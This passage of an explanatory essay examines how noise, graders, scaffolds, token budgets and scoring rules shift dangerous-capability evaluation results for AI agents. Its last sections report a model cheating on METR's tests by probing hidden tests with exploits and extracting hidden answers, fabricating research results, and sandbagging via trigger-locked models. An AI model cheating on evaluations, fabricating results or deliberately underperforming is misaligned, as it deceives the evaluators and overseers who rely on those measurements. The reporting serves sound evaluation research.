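A model can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday partly because its output is deliberately randomized. Language models usually pick each next token (a word or part of one) at random from a list of likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, so identical runs should give identical results.

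An agent's score can change when the same test is repeated. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs by coding agents. It tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, on 500 software repairs attempted ten times each. A single agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across the ten runs. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and temperature 0 did not reduce it. Even at temperature 0, the hardware's arithmetic has small rounding differences, which depend partly on how the server groups requests.

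Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs at temperature 0 on the same repair involving Django's Paginator component. The runs were identical for 93 tokens and diverged at the 94th. One continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with a plan to check Django's source code, searched a whole directory and succeeded. Runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their length, and everything the model writes afterward depends on what it has already written.

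This closely resembles Katz's indeterminate systems, except that a benchmark adds up hundreds of such outcomes, so most of the chance variation cancels out. The split into thirds that METR found would produce a standard deviation of 1.3 points on 500 tasks, close to the 1.5 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on other models and tasks. A single run of 500 tasks would then give a fairly dependable verdict if the model's average on those tasks were at least 3 points from the pass mark. If the average were 1 point away, two runs would disagree 38% of the time.

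Dangerous-capability tests are rarely that long. Cybench, the harder of the two hacking benchmarks in the joint exercise, has 40 tasks. If its tasks varied as much as the software repairs did, the standard deviation of a single run would be about 5 points instead of 1.5.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs of each agent are needed to tell two agents apart with 80% power, meaning that a real difference is detected four times out of five. With the median variation, detecting a difference of 10 points takes one run, 2 points takes 9 and 1 point takes 36. Comparing one agent with a fixed pass mark takes roughly half as many, because only the agent's score is uncertain. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs, so an evaluator needs far more runs to reach a firm verdict on a close case than to leave it open.

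Evaluators also have to specify which success rate a pass mark applies to. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The same runs therefore fall below a 50% pass mark if evaluators score the average attempt, but above it if they score the best of five.

### Memory, time limits and broken environments

An agent's test score depends partly on the memory and processing power of the computer it works on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest ended a task if it exceeded the recommended memory or processing power even for a moment, and the loosest had no limit. With nothing else changed, the score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest.

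Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 percentage points while the error rate fell by only 1.6. The agent was now solving tasks by methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models began by installing standard data-analysis tools and, under the strict limit, ran out of memory before writing any code, while models that wrote the mathematics from scratch could continue.

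In the formula, the effect of the machine's memory belongs mostly in b. The same machine produces the same shift each time, so an evaluator who reruns the test on it will never notice the shift. How much the shift affects the verdict depends on how close the model already was to the mark. On a 100-task test with a 50% mark, a six-point shift from 47% to 53% raises the chance of reaching the mark from 27% to 73%, while one from 30% to 36% leaves the chance well below 1%.

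Other benchmarks are less sensitive. On 227 tasks from SWE-bench, an older set of software repair tasks, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it hasn't measured the effect. It recommends skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

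In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 tasks. Several tasks that no model had ever solved turned out to be solvable, and the biggest gains came on tasks where the failures were due to drift in the environment, mismatched resources or faulty specifications. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench recalibrated memory, processors and time using Anthropic's method and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which the leading models now rarely or never reach. The new version numbers indicate whether users need to run the models again, because the agent's environment changed, or regrade the old runs, because the checking program changed. After these changes, it is unclear what a pass mark set on version 2.0 would mean on version 4.0.

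The model itself may also differ from one test to the next. A hosting company may store its weights at lower precision to save memory, limit how much text it can process at once, or format requests with the wrong template. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that such faults are hard to detect from overall scores. It advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and investigate any results far from the developer's own. This works for public benchmarks, but an outside group with a private test for weapons knowledge has no published score to compare with.

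Not every setting matters, however. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that changing the agents' instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect on success rates. A higher temperature hurt one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect, and Seah and colleagues call the weakness of the other effects somewhat unexpected. These results suggest that scores are not arbitrary. But with two models and 119 tasks, the exercise could have missed shifts of a few points, which are enough to change a verdict near the pass mark.

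### When another model does the grading

The invented case is ideal for grading because the model either returns the contents of the secret file or doesn't. Many tests have no such check. If the task is to write a laboratory plan or hold a conversation, the result needs a judge, and for thousands of answers the judge is usually another language model with written instructions.

Such graders can be very consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a grader judged whether agents that had not looked at every file they were supposed to check admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. Eight repeat judgments were unanimous in 91.1% of 774 cases, and the overall rate of false claims barely changed. Most of the remaining disagreement was over borderline cases of the category the study set out to count. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), by contrast, a grader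 scored the relevance of answers twice with identical source material and gave 0.49 the first time and 0.41 the second.

Scores vary more between different graders than between repeated runs of the same grader. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Microsoft of how often AI systems avoid deceiving users. One system held 120 conversations with a simulated user. A single grading model scored these conversations five times and rated 81% to 83% of them acceptable. New conversations from the same scenarios gave 82% to 87%. When other models graded the original transcripts, the rate ranged from 80% to 95%.

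Two graders can report similar rates and still disagree about individual cases. The graders that reported 82% and 80% labeled 26 of the 120 conversations differently. Of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. Changing the grader also changed which of three AI systems looked most honest. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that a release decision should probably not depend on a gap smaller than the shift caused by reasonable changes to the method.

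The wording of a grader's instructions can matter as much as the choice of grader. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess them under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The grader judged 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful under one version and 37.5% under another. Most of that difference came from surface wording, such as calling the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of an "expert in AI safety assessment". If the pass mark had been at most 25% harmful answers, the model would have passed under six versions and failed under the other six.

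This experiment measured safety behavior, meaning how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked for one, rather than what the model is capable of. The headline figure comes from the most extreme of the six models, and GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 points. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were the most sensitive, at 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. Graders seem least dependable where people would also disagree. Since Zhang had no human labels to compare with, nobody knows which of the twelve versions was closest to the truth.

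The other part of the joint exercise compared graders with people, in tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information in nine languages. Human annotators disagreed with one grader's pass-or-fail decisions in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and with a second grader's in 23% to 41%. The graders were usually more lenient. Some passed an agent that had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, while the humans counted partial compliance as a failure. A capability test graded by a model runs the same kind of risk, but these studies tested behavior, so they don't establish how large the risk is there. A detailed answer key ought to reduce it.

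### How to combine several repeats

If one test is unreliable near the pass mark, evaluators will want to run several, and then they need a rule for combining the results. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026), a study of training data, shows how much the verdict depends on that rule. Developers often label practice problems as hard if a model's success rate on them is below a set mark, so each label is itself a verdict with a pass mark. The study examined these labels for 1,023 mathematics problems and a small open model, using a mark of 10%.

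Chakma and colleagues first tested one unchanged model twice, with 32 attempts at each problem. Of the problems that either test labeled hard, 80% were labeled hard by both. The overlap between separately trained copies of the model was 75%, so most of the apparent difference between the copies was sampling noise. The disagreements clustered around the 10% mark, as the formula predicts. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap fell to between 63% and 73%. They project that reaching 90% would take about 242 attempts per problem.

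Then they changed only how the five training runs were combined. The published method started from problems below the mark and removed any that had earned no reward in at least one run, leaving 74 of 292 candidates. Removing only those that had earned no reward in any of the five left 228. Each run alone gave between 145 and 150. Chakma and colleagues point out that if a problem must get the same label in every run, the set keeps changing as runs are added instead of settling on the right one, because each new run is another chance for a borderline problem to drop out.

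The same thing would happen to a safety verdict. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 45%, the pass mark is 50%, and the developer runs five tests of 100 fresh tasks each. If the developer adds safeguards whenever any one test reaches the mark, it will add them about 58% of the time. If it pools all 500 results into one score, it will add them about 1% of the time. The first rule in effect lowers the pass mark, and lowers it further with every added test. A developer who prefers that rule out of caution would do better to lower the mark openly and pool the results.

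Official guidance now covers much of the statistics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running several trials per task, calculating in advance how many tasks the purpose requires, comparing automated graders with human judgments, and reporting the uncertainty of every result. It also asks evaluators to keep full records, including the model version, the hosting company and the exact settings, so that others can repeat the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that the conference, a leading one in machine learning, make reproducibility a condition for papers that make such claims, explicitly including claims that a model has or has not crossed a threshold.

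The Network's document does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in it, report a score of 48% with an interval from 43% to 53%, and still have no rule for deciding whether that result meets a pass mark of 50%.

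## How elicitation changes the score

In the invented case, the model solved 17 networks with one scaffold, two hours per network and one attempt at each. Changing any of those settings could change the score without changing the model. The score has a cliff if a small change in settings raises it sharply. A 20-point gain from ten more minutes per network would be a cliff, but the same gain from 25 times the computing power would only show that the score rises with added resources, which still matters a great deal for safety.

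### Prompt and answer format

The easiest thing to change is the question format. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by elimination or luck, but it has to produce the answer to an open question itself. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same items in both formats. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the models scored 9.2 points higher when they were shown the answer options. On two tests of safety behavior they scored lower with the options, by 4.8 points for social bias and 19.6 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

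A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of each difference may come from the grading. Gringras also didn't test dangerous capabilities. MMLU is the closest of these tests to a dangerous-capability test.

Nine points is a large difference for a change of format that takes no effort. But the two formats are different tests with little in between, so an evaluator can't move from one to the other in small steps and look for a jump in the score. Picking the right laboratory step from a list of four is easier than thinking of it, and evaluators have to decide which of these an attacker would need to do. Rewording alone seems to matter less for agents, since it had no significant effect in the joint exercise.

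### Scaffold and tools

Scaffolds differ in their tools, what they show the model at each step, and whether they make it plan ahead or check its work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks involving web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. On the 86 harder tasks, the scores from the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

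The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it halves to 14 points if those runs are counted as wrong answers. The ReAct agents also had a different web tool from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

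METR (2026) found almost no effect in a different setting, when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. METR resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what you would expect if the two were equally good. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Claude Code and Codex are mostly for work alongside a person, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present.

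So the loop that apparently hurt Opus 4.7 on assistant tasks didn't hurt Opus 4.5 on software tasks. Gringras found something similar on safety benchmarks. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results overall, but it had large effects on individual models, in opposite directions. An evaluator can't tell from a scaffold's general record whether it suits a particular model and test, so they have to try more than one scaffold.

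### Token and time budgets

An agent uses up tokens as it plans, runs commands, reads the results and corrects its mistakes. If it reaches the token limit before finishing, the run counts as a failure, and this is most likely on long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that would take that person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week of work takes billions.

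AISI and Irregular, which also runs cyber evaluations, each raised the token limits on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a shift that could take it across a capability threshold.

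Those two budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so the score rises gradually, by 5.4 points per doubling, and 10% more tokens would add less than one point. At that rate, the model in the invented case would need about 2.6 times its budget to solve the three networks it was missing.

AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a large change in Katz's proportional sense, but the added cost is trivial to anyone planning a serious attack. A score can therefore rise without a cliff and still badly mislead, because the evaluators stopped when a few more dollars would have raised it.

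The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI measures time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased its estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress because it makes results comparable over time.

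Outside hacking, the results are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with one scaffold, and compared scores at typical published budgets with scores at larger ones. The last column of the table shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
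|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

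Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by just 37%, and its gain per doubling was nearly as large as FrontierMath's. (The FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models.) SWE-Bench Pro had leveled off by 16 million tokens, although AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The time horizon also barely changed when METR quadrupled the budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million tokens.

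AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) is partly consistent with this. Its agents solved more of the Cybench hacking tasks as spending rose, but extra spending did not meaningfully improve their results on a test of defensive work. If AISI is right, attack tests are among the evaluations that a tight budget distorts most.

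Performance on a single long task can have a cliff as the token budget grows, even when performance on a benchmark doesn't. AISI's The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test of only this task would give a score of zero at every budget below that, and the score might then jump. The tasks in a benchmark need different budgets, so each increase lets a model complete a few more and the average rises smoothly.

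### Repeated attempts

McFadyen and colleagues gave models extra attempts in two ways, by letting them resubmit within the same run and by starting them afresh several times. Resubmission raised scores by between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam). On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it wasn't. These figures count a run as successful if *any* submission was correct, even one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last submission gave lower scores on most of the benchmarks.

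Splitting a fixed total budget into ten separate runs raised success on the exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

Which of these settings is realistic depends on the attack. A hacker who runs an exploit usually finds out at once whether it worked, but somebody following a flawed laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks. Repeated attempts can also reveal an attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss before its weights were released, estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles at least once. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay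 unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

### Refusals and extra training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on a capability test a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have answered correctly. One of the tests Wallace and colleagues used requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score roughly 20% on it. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused. OpenAI then trained a version to refuse almost nothing by rewarding it for complying, and trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser. That version scored higher than the experts.

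Much of the apparent cliff, from zero to better than experts, came from the model becoming more willing to answer. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, had asked the company to show which failures were refusals and which were due to a lack of ability. OpenAI then included results for a version of the model changed only to remove refusals. A developer can avoid this confusion by testing such a version from the start. An outside group that has only the public model may record a zero that reflects refusals rather than ability.

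Removing the refusals took only light tuning. The rest of the project was a large investment, meant to match an attacker with a skilled team and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing. In biology, the extra training and the browser improved many scores, but the model fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data for that skill.

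In hacking, elicitation raised scores very little. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges, and its score on the professional-level ones rose slightly, within the margin of error. No version solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Three other elicitation methods added at most four points each. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model had never refused the hacking tasks, that it didn't try the browser in 74% of runs, and that it mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management and giving up too soon. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach the High threshold in either area.

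The amount spent on elicitation is therefore a poor predictor of how much the score changes. Showing or hiding the answer options cost nothing and moved an exam score by 9 points, while an expensive training program barely changed the hacking scores. The training result comes from one team and one model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets or better scaffolds might have raised the scores more.

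### When every step has to succeed

The scoring rule can turn a model's gradual improvement into a jump in its score. Suppose an attack has 30 independent steps, the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The model then completes the attack with probability *p*³⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 30 | Average share completed before the first failure |
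|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 90% | 4% | 29% |
| 95% | 21% | 50% |
| 98% | 55% | 74% |
| 99% | 74% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 98% |

If a model's success rate on each step of an attack improves from 95% to 98%, its score rises by about 33 points when evaluators count only complete attacks, by about 24 when they give credit for progress up to the first failure, and by 3 when they grade every step separately.

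Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 95% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 98% reliability that length rises to about 34 steps, and at 99% to about 69. Plotted against per-step reliability, *p*, this looks like a cliff of the second kind, because the length grows without limit as *p* approaches its maximum of 100%. The change looks much less abrupt when plotted against the error rate, 1 − *p*, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

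The shape of the curve for the 30-step attack depends on the scale in the same way. Plotted against *p*, the score is almost flat up to 85% and then climbs ever more steeply to 100%. Katz measures sensitivity to *proportional* changes, and if we do the same for the error rate, the curve flattens at both ends. Halving the error rate per step from 30% to 15% adds less than one percentage point to the score, and halving it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds about three. The score is most sensitive at an error rate of one in 30, where the model completes 36% of attacks.

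On this scale the score has a cliff of the first kind, but a gentle one. To go from completing 10% of attacks to 90%, the model has to cut its error rate about 21-fold, from 7.4% per step to 0.35%. Adding steps doesn't make the cliff steeper. A 300-step attack has nearly the same curve, shifted to error rates a tenth as high.

A pass mark makes the change far steeper. Suppose a test consists of 100 such attacks and the pass mark is 50%. If the error rate per step falls from just 3.0% to 1.7%, the true success rate rises from 40% to 60%, and the chance of passing rises from 2% to 98% (see the table in the previous section).

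The Last Ones is a real test of this kind, with 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, those results would correspond to 98.4% and 96.3% reliability per step. With ten attempts each, the gap could also be due to chance. The same newer version completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A count of full completions can't show a model getting closer to its first success, but the average number of steps completed can, and AISI also plots that average for The Last Ones.

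Partial credit isn't necessarily the better measure. If only a completed attack causes harm, the completion rate is the relevant measure for a capability threshold, and the average number of steps completed is useful mainly as an early warning.

Real models also violate the assumptions behind *p*³⁰. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, with the whole plan supplied. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first step, but by the 15th turn even the best in that experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per step fell during a run, partly because a model that could see its own earlier mistakes was more likely to make new ones. This is the closest thing in the evidence to Katz's burning gas, since errors that lead to more errors could make success collapse over a narrow range. But models that reason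 before answering did not become more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Models can also notice and fix mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's time-horizon curves alone can't show whether the risk of failure per step is constant. Tasks that each have a constant risk, but a different one from task to task, can produce the same curve as tasks whose risk rises as the agent works. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and for five frontier models in METR's older data they are evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao thinks settling the question will require experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

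### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated much the same arithmetic a few years ago. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how the models were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that they showed that scores requiring an exactly correct answer jump, while smoother measures of the same models improve steadily.

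Later work has found evidence of both abrupt and predictable improvement. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plotted the scores of 19 models on multi-step problems against the computing power used in training. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and then rose sharply. Yet a regression fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last. In one set of problems, the last step was a simple division, so the weaker models more likely failed because of errors accumulated in earlier steps than because they lacked an ability.

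Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), studied pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On certain tasks, abilities appeared only after the loss fell below a particular level, even with smoother scoring. Improvement starts at that level but could still be gradual from there. Loss is also an unreliable warning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, describes two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do when the data changed.

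A smooth average can also hide jumps in its parts. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) breaks the smooth loss curve down by token and argues that models learn different tokens in steps, at different points in training. Averaging over many tasks likewise smooths how a benchmark score changes with the token budget. A capability threshold usually concerns one particular ability, so smooth gains in general performance are weak evidence that this ability will arrive gradually. A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is also weak evidence that the ability arrived suddenly.

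### Whether the sensitivities peak together

Katz's second check is whether a system becomes sensitive to everything at once. In the 30-step formula it does, because a better prompt, a better tool and more memory would all work by lowering the error rate. Cutting errors by 10% adds about 4 percentage points to the score if the model completes 36% of attacks, but less than one point if it completes 1% or 95%.

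In these measurements, the effect of elicitation varied with the test and the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, tokens beyond the usual budget added almost nothing, while resubmission added 14.4 points. On FrontierMath, extra tokens added 11.7 points, but splitting the budget among ten runs added only 2.8. Removing refusals greatly changed one of gpt-oss's biology scores but made no difference to its hacking scores. In Gringras's experiment, a scaffold that broke questions into parts lowered Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

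Each elicitation choice seems to relieve a different bottleneck, such as too little working time, no chance to correct a mistake, or refusal to answer. If the outcome depended on a single close balance between competing processes, as in the burning gas, a test sensitive to one of these choices should have been sensitive to most of them.

This evidence is indirect, since it compares different models on different tests. None of these studies varied every elicitation choice on a single model series below, at and above a suspected cliff. Even in that experiment, a score couldn't go below 0% or above 100%, so its sensitivity to each choice would have to shrink near those limits, whatever was happening inside the model. If the sensitivities all peaked at mid-range scores, that would be little evidence of a cliff unless the peak was also narrow.

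### Whether testers can find what users will find

This elicitation happens before release or soon after it, and some people doubt that testers can ever do enough, since they have weeks and users have years. OpenAI accepted only suggestions from METR that it could carry out within 14 business days. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main time-horizon study and less on the others. Starace also cites an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Token prices keep falling, so a budget that only a laboratory can afford today may be ordinary in two years. And with open weights, somebody can apply a training method that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests.

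The reply is that testers have advantages most users lack. They can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They have the correct answers, so they can tell a model after each attempt whether it was right, and they can try hundreds of times without anyone noticing. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its own best methods, which few attackers could match. METR's scaffold comparison also supports this reply, because two heavily engineered products gave no significant advantage over METR's general-purpose scaffolds. That comparison covered only two models and one kind of work, so it shows only that product development doesn't always give a large advantage over general-purpose scaffolds.

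If later improvements come only from users applying known methods with more tokens, testers can measure how the score rises with the token budget and estimate where it is heading. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, and it checks whether a model is still reaching harder tasks when the budget runs out. Models often are at present. All ten that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

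If the improvement comes from a new method, there is no existing curve to extrapolate. The developer of a closed model can at least retest it when the method appears, and add safeguards or restrict access. Wallace and colleagues point out that a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after releasing a model's weights. They tried to find the worst case beforehand, because determined attackers may train the released model further.

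## When the model cheats or holds back

Evaluators choose the scaffold, the budget and the pass mark, but they can't fully control how the model behaves during the test. A model can raise its score by cheating, or lower it by refusing a task or doing badly on purpose.

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship model that OpenAI had not yet released, but cheating spoiled the results. METR ran its usual software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, though it did not report the rate. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

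METR's estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The rule also affects the model's ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview at 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but would be far ahead of both at 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

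METR instead based its verdict on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed the model below the High threshold, which is lower than Critical. So the verdict stayed the same even though the score varied 24-fold depending on the scoring rule. This is only moderately reassuring, because the benchmark scores came from the developer, and a trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has jumped ahead of it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

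### Whether the scoring rule creates a cliff

Changing the scoring rule is a discrete choice, not a small disturbance in Katz's sense, so evaluators can't vary the rule gradually and measure how quickly the result changes. But reasonable evaluators could choose different rules, and their results can then differ as much as they would across a performance cliff.

Suppose the model in the invented case breaks into 16 of the 40 practice networks and fails on 18. On the other 6, it finds the secret file in a setup log that the evaluators forgot to delete. Its score is 40% if those six runs count as failures, 47% if the evaluators discard them, and 55% if they count as successes. Only the last score reaches the pass mark of 50%. On a test like this, scores under the strictest and most lenient rules differ by at most the share of runs with cheating, here 15 percentage points.

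A time horizon has no such limit. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths, and it has few long tasks to pin down the far end of that curve. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR usually runs each task six times, so those five tasks give only 30 runs, and a few decisions about what counts as cheating could change the estimate a lot.

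The best way to score cheating depends on the threshold. If the question is whether a model could replace AI researchers, a faked result is worthless, and OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol fabricate research results in internal use. Counting cheating as failure makes sense there, though it may underestimate a model that took a shortcut but could have done the work honestly. If the question is whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, breaking into the test environment is close to the ability being tested, so scoring it as a failure discards evidence of it. The cleanest solution is to fix the flaw the model exploited and run the task again, but that takes time, and METR already needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model.

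Detection, unlike the scoring rule, can vary by degrees. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. Any cheating they miss counts as a success, and stricter reviewers will reclassify more borderline runs. The amount of cheating can also vary. METR believes it depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task, and OpenAI found that cheating and fabrication could be more pronounced when the instructions stressed persistence. An evaluator could change that wording step by step and see whether the estimate jumps. METR's three figures can't be used to test this because they all come from the same runs.

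### Refusing, and pretending not to know

Evaluators can see and count refusals, then test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Sandbagging is harder to deal with because deliberately wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes.

Researchers have studied holding back by building models that hide a known ability, so that they can check whether a detector finds it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues worked with "password-locked" models, which *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) describes as fine-tuned to hide an ability unless a specific string appears in the prompt. The models in the 2026 study do the reverse, showing their full ability on grade-school mathematics problems unless the prompt contains an "audit marker".

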